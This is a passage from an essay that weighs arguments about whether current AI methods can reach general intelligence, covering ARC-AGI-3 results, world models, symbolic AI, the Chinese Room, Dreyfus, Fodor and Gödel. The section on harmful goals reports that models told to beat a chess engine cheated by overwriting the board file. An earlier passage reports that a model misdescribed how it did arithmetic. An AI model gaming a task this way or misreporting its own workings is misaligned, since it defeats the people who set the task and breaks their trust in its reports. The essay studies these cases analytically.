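The foundation had said in advance that to beat the test, an AI would have to match human efficiency on games it had never seen. Astra did so, using fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels when run with OpenAI's context management and at its highest reasoning setting. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet also said at the launch that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. It would now be unreasonable to say that current methods cannot produce efficient learning at all.

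It is less clear how far the result extends. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Move counts also measure only the experience gained during a game. Chollet's formula divides by priors too, and Astra began each game with far more training than any person has had. Astra's standard run also cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while a human tester cost about $13.

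Chollet's position is also hard to refute with any single test, because the foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and designs a new benchmark once AI systems solve the old one. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But if ordinary improvements in the same methods solve each new test within months, there is less and less reason to think those methods are missing something.

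### Learning continually from experience

Astra learned the games without any change to its weights. Everything it worked out was in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves notes for the next one. A language model starts its next conversation with the same weights, unlike a person, who is changed by a week at a new job.

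An AI bookkeeper that discovers one client always sends invoices in the wrong currency can remember this for the rest of the conversation, or save a note to read tomorrow. For a fact like this, a note is nearly as good as a memory. Skills are harder to write down. An experienced negotiator could fill a notebook with advice, but reading it every morning wouldn't make a beginner an experienced negotiator. If general intelligence requires learning skills like this, better notes may not be enough, and experience may have to change the model's weights.

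Continual learning is technically difficult because the same weights store many abilities. Training a model on this week's work can damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from every customer would also pick up their mistakes.

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI has learned much of what human data can teach it in fields such as mathematics and coding. They think future agents should learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on real results rather than people's opinions of the output. Sutton went further in an interview with Patel that year. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next rather than what will happen next, and that it has no goal by which to judge whether its words worked.

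OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly told Patel that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines a future superintelligence as a very capable student who goes out to learn jobs, rather than a system that already knows them all. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

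A forum post from late 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, uses DeepMind's AlphaStar to show why fixed weights could be a problem. AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. By the post's generous estimate, a human professional needs 23 years of practice, and so learns more than 2,500 times faster. Because its weights were fixed, AlphaStar also could not learn its opponents' habits. The post reports a conjecture by some top players that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the same few opponents met it repeatedly and learned how it played.

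The comparison is less useful for language models, because AlphaStar brought no broad knowledge to the game. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The post's author also asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and said that even a millionfold increase in scale might not change this. AlphaEvolve had already improved on known mathematical results by then, and Astra has since settled open problems. The author's estimate of a less than one in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032 relied partly on that claim, so it now looks much too confident.

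Developers have also adopted part of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is learning from experience, although it happens before release and on tasks the developer chose. Companies can also train each new model on records of the previous model's work. A company that releases a model every few months therefore has a slow form of continual learning across successive models, although no single model keeps learning after release.

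A good test would give a model with fixed weights an unfamiliar job, let it keep notes, and check whether after six months it had improved as much as a capable new employee. If it had, lasting changes to the weights would not be necessary. ARC-AGI-3 is much too short for this, since the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. It does show that saving and summarising text can achieve more than Sutton's criticism would suggest. We don't yet know whether the same approach works for skills that take months to acquire.

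### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that text, which language models learn from, leaves out most of what a child discovers by watching and touching things, such as what happens to a cup pushed off a table. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model it can use to predict the results of its actions before taking them.

Video contains more of this information, but predicting video exactly is wasteful. If a car approaches a junction, it matters whether it will turn, while the movement of each leaf on the trees behind it is unpredictable and irrelevant. A model that has to predict every pixel spends much of its effort on the leaves. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead:

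1. One network, an encoder, turns the part of a video that the system can see into a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder does the same for a part that is hidden or comes later.
3. A predictor network estimates the second list from the first. In a robot, it also takes the planned action into account.
4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the second list.

The loss for one example is roughly

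loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖²

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, a is the action if there is one, E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. Because the comparison is between summaries, the encoders can leave out the leaves. They could also cheat by giving the same numbers for every video, which would make the loss zero and the summaries useless. One common safeguard makes the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, so that training cannot adjust both directly to agree.

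A robot can use the predictor to plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions with the summary of a picture of the goal, then choosing the action whose result is closest. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command without having seen them before. So far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, which hopes to extend the method to cause and effect outside the physical world, such as the steps needed to enter a new market.

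JEPA is a narrow technique, because it minimises one fixed, measurable loss. LeCun therefore disagrees with the scaling camp about which objective and which data to use. If he is right, general intelligence may need a new method, but that method could still be narrow in the same sense as pretraining.

LeCun's evidence is mostly about practical skill. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that AI still cannot drive a car everywhere a person can, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without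 training.

One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair point about the 20 hours, but it partly supports LeCun, who thinks machines lack those years of watching and moving. Another reader pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Waymo's have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, plus billions in simulation. A learner who practises for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. This exaggerates the difference in learning speed, since most of those miles were ordinary service rather than necessary practice, but the difference is clearly still large.

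ARC-AGI-3 counts against the broader claim that systems built on text prediction can't form world models. Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behaved and planned several moves ahead, which it could hardly have done without some model of cause and effect. But the games are turn-based and always respond to the same move in the same way, unlike driving, where the road may be wet or a cyclist might swerve. LeCun's claim about the physical world would be much harder to defend if a language model with a modest amount of added video and robot training could learn to handle an unfamiliar machine about as quickly as a person.

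LeCun's own method, JEPA, also needs better results. It has shown that predicting summaries can be useful for robots, but it has produced nothing with the range of a frontier language model. Large AI companies, including Google DeepMind, are working on world models too. If they succeed by attaching one to a language model, the result might look more like another refinement of current methods than a replacement for them. A system could also become competent at almost any job done on a computer and still be very bad at physical tasks such as kitchen work. LeCun's examples would then matter much less under a definition of general intelligence that covers only cognitive work.

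### Explicit symbolic structure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at applying rules to cases unlike those in their training. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. Given a number that ends in 1, it tends to change the last digit to 0, because its training never required a 1 there. A person sees that the rule is "copy the number", and a computer program can state that rule with a variable, output = x, which works for any number.

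Marcus wants systems that combine learning with explicit symbols of this kind, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he repeats his prediction that scaling will not lead to AGI and says the field needs new architectures. He quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that researchers will find a design that improves on today's transformer networks as much as those improved on their predecessors. The quote doesn't fully support the headline, because Altman predicts a better architecture without saying that AGI depends on it.

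Explicit structure initially had a clear advantage on ARC-AGI-3. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that did no learning. It mapped every screen it reached and every action that led from one screen to another, and explored systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview games, far more than agents built on frontier language models. Within a year, Astra had solved almost every level of a harder set without such a program.

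Language models now also use symbolic tools. They write code and run it, and they submit mathematical proofs to software that checks every step. According to ARC Prize (2026), the leading open-source entry at the June milestone of the 2026 competition was a small language model that played the games by writing Python. When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols in a maze game. It also checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

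Combining symbolic and neural methods can help even when both are weak. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a purely symbolic program scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Together with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. These are the developers' own figures, and the two competition scores may not be strictly comparable.

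Marcus was right that exact rules are better than learned approximations for arithmetic, proof and search, so a network alone is not the best tool for everything. Many of the most impressive recent systems use both exact rules and learned networks.

Models learned to write programs through ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, and programming languages existed long before them, so a model's use of a code interpreter does not show that current methods lack symbolic structure. If access to an interpreter provides all the symbolic structure that general intelligence needs, developers already have it, and the continuation scenario requires no new architecture. Marcus's argument depends on the stronger claim that symbols must be part of the model's own design.

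Astra's play is evidence against that stronger claim. The foundation's standard setup supplies no code interpreter, yet Astra invented a compact notation for each game. For instance, it wrote "9−=(39,4)" to record where to click to shorten one of the moving parts. Nobody had built this notation into the network. A network can apparently learn to work with explicit symbols by writing them down, much as people do on paper.

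Marcus still has a good argument about reliability. The network has to decide which program to write, and the computer will run that program as written even if it's the wrong one. His case for building symbols into the design will look much stronger if such errors persist as models improve, and weaker if models without external tools can correctly apply a newly invented rule to long inputs unlike anything in their training.

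## Arguments that machines do not understand

Researchers who think current methods lack an ingredient expect machines to fail at some task, such as learning a new job or handling an unfamiliar object. Other critics, mostly philosophers, argue that a computer could succeed at all of this and still have no mind. These claims need different evidence, because watching a model prove theorems shows that it can do so, but not whether it grasps what they mean.

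In a 2019 interview quoted in Commonweal, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished intelligence from consciousness. For him, intelligence is about what a system can do, such as finding the right means to its ends, while consciousness is subjective experience. "Understanding" can refer to either. People say a mechanic understands engines because she can repair them, but they may also mean that she has thoughts about engines, which a repair manual doesn't have.

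### The Chinese Room

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known argument that computers lack understanding. He directed it at programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. The Yale programs could draw similar conclusions, and some AI researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

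Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, calls this claim "strong AI". He has no objection to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind. To test strong AI, he imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which symbols to hand back based on the shapes of the ones he receives. The sheets contain a story and some questions, though he doesn't know this. By following the rules, he gives answers that look exactly like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the story. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

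Behind the thought experiment is a short argument:

1. Programs are syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have semantic content. The belief that it is raining is about rain, and the weather makes it true or false.
3. Syntax alone does not suffice for semantics.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

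The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people deny that thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. The dispute is mostly about premise 3, and the room is meant to show that it is true.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

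The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a response by the philosophers Ned Block and David Cole, who think that if Searle memorised the program, there would be something like two people in his head. If someone asked in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer wouldn't be Searle's, because his memories and opinions would have no influence on it. If anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle, so his own failure to understand it doesn't show that no one does.

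Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second person is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers show understanding. By the same standard, he says, a stomach might understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle's objection is a good one against anyone who claims that the system in the Chinese room must understand Chinese. But Searle needs to show that the system can't understand it. The man's ignorance of Chinese does not show this, since no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either.

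The thought experiment is also hard to picture accurately. A language model the size of Chinchilla needs about 140 billion operations to write one token, which would take the man about 4,400 years at one operation a second. Speed doesn't affect Searle's argument, but we judge what the system would understand by picturing a clerk with a rule book, which is very unlike the process Searle describes.

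Proponents of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things it sees and handles. Searle points out that this concedes part of his case, that symbol handling alone isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he doesn't know that some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's arm.

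This answer again treats the man's ignorance as the system's. Many philosophers also think a word's meaning depends partly on connections outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still meant elms. The robot's symbols might similarly refer to hamburgers even if no part of the robot knows it.

The Chinese Room therefore leaves premise 3 plausible but unproven. It is still a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims that a machine understands, because they must explain what gives the machine's symbols meaning, beyond the fact that its answers are right. One explanation, given in the robot reply, is that the symbols get their meaning from the machine's contact with the world.

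### Bender and Koller's octopus

Language models that learn only from text seem to lack that contact. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that such models therefore can't learn meaning. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. The relation M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. If e is "Open the window!", i might be the wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Training only on text gives a model many examples of e but none of i, so on this view no amount of text could teach it M.

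In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies with praise, because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

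Searle assumes that a machine could converse perfectly and denies that this would prove understanding. Bender and Koller make a riskier claim, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and one of its outputs was "strap the sticks to your chest and run away". They also gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals". None of its five completions gave eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

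That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which also learned from text alone. OpenAI reported that, after seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in one test and about 80% of three-digit ones.

One reason is that text contains more than isolated expressions. Bender and Koller concede that online code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, but they argue that a developer would have to equip a model to recognise and interpret these tests. Ordinary pretraining, however, already rewards using them. Predicting the 5 in "add(2, 3) == 5" lowers the loss, and working out the sum is a reliable way to predict it.

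They also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. This doesn't follow, because a finite procedure can cover unlimited cases. A child who learns to add can work out sums that nobody has ever written down.

Text can reveal a lot about the structure of a world the reader has never seen. Suppose a book gives the distances between a hundred towns. Those distances fix the shape of the map, although the reader can't tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Learning the true positions of three towns that are not in a straight line is enough to place the other 97. Similarly, a model might learn from text how thousands of things relate to one another. Even if Bender and Koller are right that text alone can't connect the model's words to the world, a small amount of other data, such as a few pictures, might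 be enough.

### Images and internal representations

Developers now train most frontier models on images as well as text, and often on audio or video. Bender and Koller say that a model could learn meaning from form combined with such data. In one of their examples, a model has text and photographs but nothing connecting them, so it can't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captioned images supply that connection. Reinforcement learning on code also trains a model on the results of running its programs. Their argument is about training on text alone, so it doesn't apply to current frontier models.

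Some of their evidence suggests that learning a language also requires interaction with another person. They cite a study in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and another in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. The children who watched television had pictures but no one to interact with. If machines need interaction too, captioned images won't be enough. But these studies show how children learn from a modest amount of language, and a model trained on trillions of words may be able to learn in another way.

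Researchers can also look for signs of meaning inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They could use the network's internal activity to work out which pieces were on which squares. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The network had learned a usable model of the board from form alone.

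A larger study, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that internal features representing Texas linked "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Some other features responded to the same idea in English, French and Chinese, so they were not tied to one language.

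These interventions are better evidence than a correct answer alone, because they show that the model uses an internal representation to reach the answer. But the researchers got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one arithmetic example, Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and separately working out its last digit. When asked for its method, it described carrying the one. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can therefore be inaccurate.

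Searle could still say that the Texas feature is one more symbol, and no experiment of this kind would force him to change his mind. Bender and Koller face a harder choice, because they admit that accurate translation learned from separate collections of text in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can respond this way to every success, but then the argument no longer predicts any failures.

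### Minds and living bodies

Searle believes that the brain produces understanding through its physical and chemical powers, as other organs produce milk or bile, a view called biological naturalism. He allows that Martians made of different material might have minds, and that people might build a machine that thinks, provided that it duplicates the relevant powers of a brain. He argues that simulating the brain, even neuron by neuron, would not be enough, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

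The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A computer program can run unchanged on different machines, but Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. He also thinks conscious experience is closely tied to how the brain keeps the body alive, for example by regulating its temperature and heart rate. If so, consciousness may require life, and making a language model more capable would not bring it closer to being conscious.

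Functionalists disagree because they define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material, much as people call anything that holds a door open a door stop. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and avoidance, so an animal with a very different nervous system could feel it. In a well-known argument that supports functionalism, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the chips could not support experience, the person's experience would have to fade or vanish without the person ever being able to report it, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

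A defender of Seth's view can reply that no chip could do everything a neuron does, since neurons are living cells that use energy, repair themselves and respond to chemicals from the rest of the body. Block raises a different objection by imagining the population of China phoning one another in the same pattern as the signals in a brain in pain. It seems absurd that the country would be in pain. Cole answers with an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which every neuron in his brain is conscious. Those neurons might find it equally absurd that together they produce a person who understands English.

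Nobody has found an experiment that would settle whether machines understand. Both sides can point to examples that suit them, because some simulations reproduce the real thing and others don't. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds. Consciousness might be like wetness, but problem-solving seems much more like addition, because a proof is just as correct if a system without experiences wrote it.

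### What the arguments imply for forecasts

Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He objects only when we learn that a program explains the behaviour, so he sets no limit on what computers can do. A machine could discover drugs, run companies and do all of AI research without understanding any of it in his sense. Accepting his argument should therefore not change how likely the continuation, new-method and non-general scenarios seem.

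*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) uses the Chinese Room and several other arguments to argue that neural networks can't produce AGI at any scale. If AGI means competence at widely different and unfamiliar tasks, the Chinese Room doesn't support that conclusion. Bui would have to rely on his other arguments, such as the claim that networks can't restructure themselves.

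*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an October 2025 essay from Against Professional Philosophy, combines philosophical objections with evidence about performance. It cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed after four or five in a simpler river-crossing puzzle. Such failures are relevant to forecasts, but later models can overcome them. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are much better evidence of what current methods can do, but they don't address the essay's philosophical objections.

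Biology could also matter to forecasts if living bodies or conscious experience turned out to be necessary for some useful ability, such as learning quickly from very few examples. They would then be part of a missing ingredient. The claim that they are necessary would be about performance, and a machine that had the ability without a living body would refute it. Other critics, including Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argue directly that machines can't match human competence.

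### Harmful goals without real desires

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a very capable AI might act against humanity, for the New York Review of Books. Searle concluded from his view of the mind that a machine uprising was not a real danger, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations". He accepted that unconscious computers could fly planes and win at chess, but argued that a malicious machine would need real malice and that real malice requires consciousness.

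Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that the danger comes from what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. A self-driving car can kill someone without wanting to, and Bostrom's scenario doesn't require malice either. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips harms people because they are in the way. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, likewise finds that Searle's review hardly engages with Bostrom's ideas.

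Häggström argues in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that even if the Chinese Room argument is right, Searle is wrong to conclude that it rules out a robot uprising. Searle admits that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. If the person with that brain can form a desire to wipe out humanity, the computer can form a corresponding state that produces the same behaviour. Häggström calls this state a "z-desire" (short for zombie desire).

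He gives chess programs as a more familiar example. A program may learn, by playing against itself, to value positions in which both its rooks are on the same column. It will then try to move them there, although no programmer told it to. Calling this a z-desire instead of a desire doesn't change the program's moves or the result of the game.

For safety purposes, it is enough to ask about functional goals. A system has a functional goal if it selects actions because they tend to produce a certain result, and selects different actions when circumstances change. If two systems would act identically in every situation, a lock or shutdown switch that stops one will also stop the other, even if only one has real desires. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to settle whether its models are conscious in order to prevent harm to people, though it would have to consider that question to know whether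 it could harm the models.

The best objection is that functional goals are too easy to find. According to Preston, Searle later argued that even syntax is not a physical property, because something has syntax only relative to an agent who interprets it that way. One might say the same about goals. Searle had already mocked the computer scientist John McCarthy for saying that thermostats have beliefs. If a thermostat also has a z-desire for a warm room, learning that an AI has z-desires tells us very little. Häggström's examples have a similar weakness. A chess program's preference for certain rook positions applies only on the board, and the program won't try to stop someone from unplugging the computer. We would need much more evidence to show that an AI would pursue one goal everywhere, against all resistance.

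Researchers can answer the first part of this objection by blocking a system's usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another. A thermostat keeps sending the same signal after its heater is disconnected, while a system with a more robust goal would look for another source of heat. The result doesn't depend on how an observer describes the system.

Some language models have already tried to reach a goal by unexpected methods. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research told several models to win against a much stronger chess program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to cheat, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position. A conventional chess program can't do this because its only possible actions are legal moves.

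The second part of the objection is harder to answer. The models that cheated were told to win, and their behaviour in one game doesn't show that they would keep a goal across different tasks or defend it against people trying to change it. A model's apparent goals may also vary with the wording of its instructions. To find out how stable these goals are, researchers have to test the same model in many situations, including some where it could gain by disobeying its instructions.

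## Arguments that machines cannot match human competence

Searle's argument allows for a computer that does everything a person can do. Other critics deny that such a computer is possible, or at least that anyone could build one. Their reasons range from the nature of bodily skill to theorems about computation, and some of their arguments predate commercial machine learning. If any of these critics is right, the continuation scenario may be impossible, however fast current models improve.

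### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), who taught philosophy at Berkeley alongside Searle, began criticising AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers then built programs out of explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who had studied how people cope with everyday situations, and argued roughly as follows:

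1. Skilled people see what matters in a situation and respond to it, mostly without consulting rules. They can do this because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life.
2. Rules can't replace this ability. Someone has to judge when each rule applies, and further rules for making that judgement only raise the same problem again.
3. Computers work only by applying rules to facts.
4. Computers therefore can't match skilled people.

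Suppose a programmer tells a robot waiter to go to any customer who raises a hand. The customer may be stretching, greeting a friend or refusing more wine. The programmer can write an exception for each case, but the exceptions have exceptions, since a customer who waves to a friend may also want the bill. A human waiter sees at once what the customer wants without working through such a list, and most of the other possibilities never occur to her.

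The Cyc project is good evidence for premise 2. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense as explicit statements. His team entered millions of them over several decades, but Cyc never acquired the general common sense he hoped for.

Learned networks give us reason to doubt premise 3. A language model follows rules in one sense, because the computer running it does exact arithmetic on the weights, but none of those rules is about customers or raised hands. Its response to a raised hand comes from many small adjustments over many examples, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of how people acquire skill than to the programs he criticized.

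In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart, an engineer, treated neural networks as a serious alternative to rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a network would reliably pick the human one only if it had needs, emotions and a body like a human's. He illustrated the danger with a story, probably a legend, about a network that the army had trained to spot tanks in photographs, but which had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Real networks have made similar mistakes. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that networks for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays could recognise which hospital had taken the image, and often did worse on images from other hospitals.

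Language models avoid much of this problem by learning from what people write. Writers mention what they find important and leave out what they don't, so a model can learn human judgements of relevance without having the human needs that shape them. A current model can explain, for example, why a laughing customer who waves across the room probably doesn't want the waiter.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. His later claim about bodies looks weak for work done on a computer but more plausible for physical skills, which leave few traces in text. For those skills, his claim is similar to LeCun's complaint that no robot can do what an eight-year-old can.

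### Fodor on inference that draws on everything

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an unusual critic, because he had done as much as any philosopher to promote the idea that thinking is computation. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that the idea works for processes such as recognising the words in a sentence but fails for ordinary reasoning about what to believe:

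1. Anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to a new question. How good an answer is also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes.
2. Computation is local. Each step depends only on the symbols it operates on and not on how they relate to everything else in the system.
3. A computer must therefore either check everything it knows, which takes too long, or use a shortcut to choose what to check. A reliable shortcut would already have to identify what is relevant.
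4. Computation of this kind therefore can't explain how people reason.

For example, a man notices at ten on Monday morning that his neighbour's car is still in her drive, and concludes that she is ill. Then he remembers that it's a public holiday. The holiday has nothing to do with cars or illness, yet it changes his conclusion, and he remembered it without searching through everything he knows.

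Premise 2 is true, but local steps can still produce a result that depends on the whole. For example, the average of a million numbers depends on all of them, and a computer finds it by adding one number at a time. Fodor's argument therefore depends on premise 3 and on how long such a computation would take.

Modern language models choose what to consider through an operation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token in its context window: a query, a key and a value. When it processes token i, it gives each token j that it can see a weight:

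weight(i, j) = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well they match, and d is the length of the lists. The sum covers all the tokens available to token i. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. If there are three earlier tokens, and the scores in the exponent are 4 for "holiday", 1 for "car" and 0 for "drive", then "holiday" gets about 94% of the weight and the other two share the rest.

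Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which is the option that Fodor thought too slow. In a context of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 5 billion comparisons each time the network applies the operation, which modern chips can handle. Training adjusted the queries and keys until they picked out tokens that helped with prediction, so nobody had to write rules about which facts are relevant to which. A fact in the context can therefore affect any conclusion, whatever its subject.

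Most of a language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, where it is harder to retrieve than information in the context. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models did not have this problem when the fact was in the prompt. Newer models can partly compensate by writing out relevant facts from their weights and reasoning about them, which moves the knowledge into the context.

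Attention doesn't fully answer Fodor's point about fit, either. A person who learns that a trusted colleague has been lying for years will reconsider many things the colleague said. A model can do this for statements in its context, but doing so doesn't revise the related knowledge in its weights. Fodor's argument has therefore lost most of its force as a claim about what computers can't do, but it still describes a weakness in models whose weights stay fixed after release. It also suggests testing whether a model detects when a fact it has learned in one subject changes the answer in another.

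### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it.

If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it can't prove G, so G is true.

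The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose some computer program has exactly my mathematical ability. What it can prove is then what some formal system F can prove.
2. F can't prove its sentence G.
3. I can see that G is true.
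4. I can therefore do something the program can't, so no program has exactly my ability.

Premise 3 depends on the assumption that human reasoning is consistent. Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional statement. To see that G is true, I have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture my mathematical reasoning, so I have to know that my reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

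People have good reason to doubt that they know this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the axioms led to a contradiction. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who have worried about assuming that human thinking is infallible. Even someone whose reasoning is consistent might not recognise F as a description of it, since F could be billions of lines long.

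Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they accept beyond doubt after careful checking. This reply accounts for slips of attention but not for Frege's case, because the fault was in an axiom on which he had built his system.

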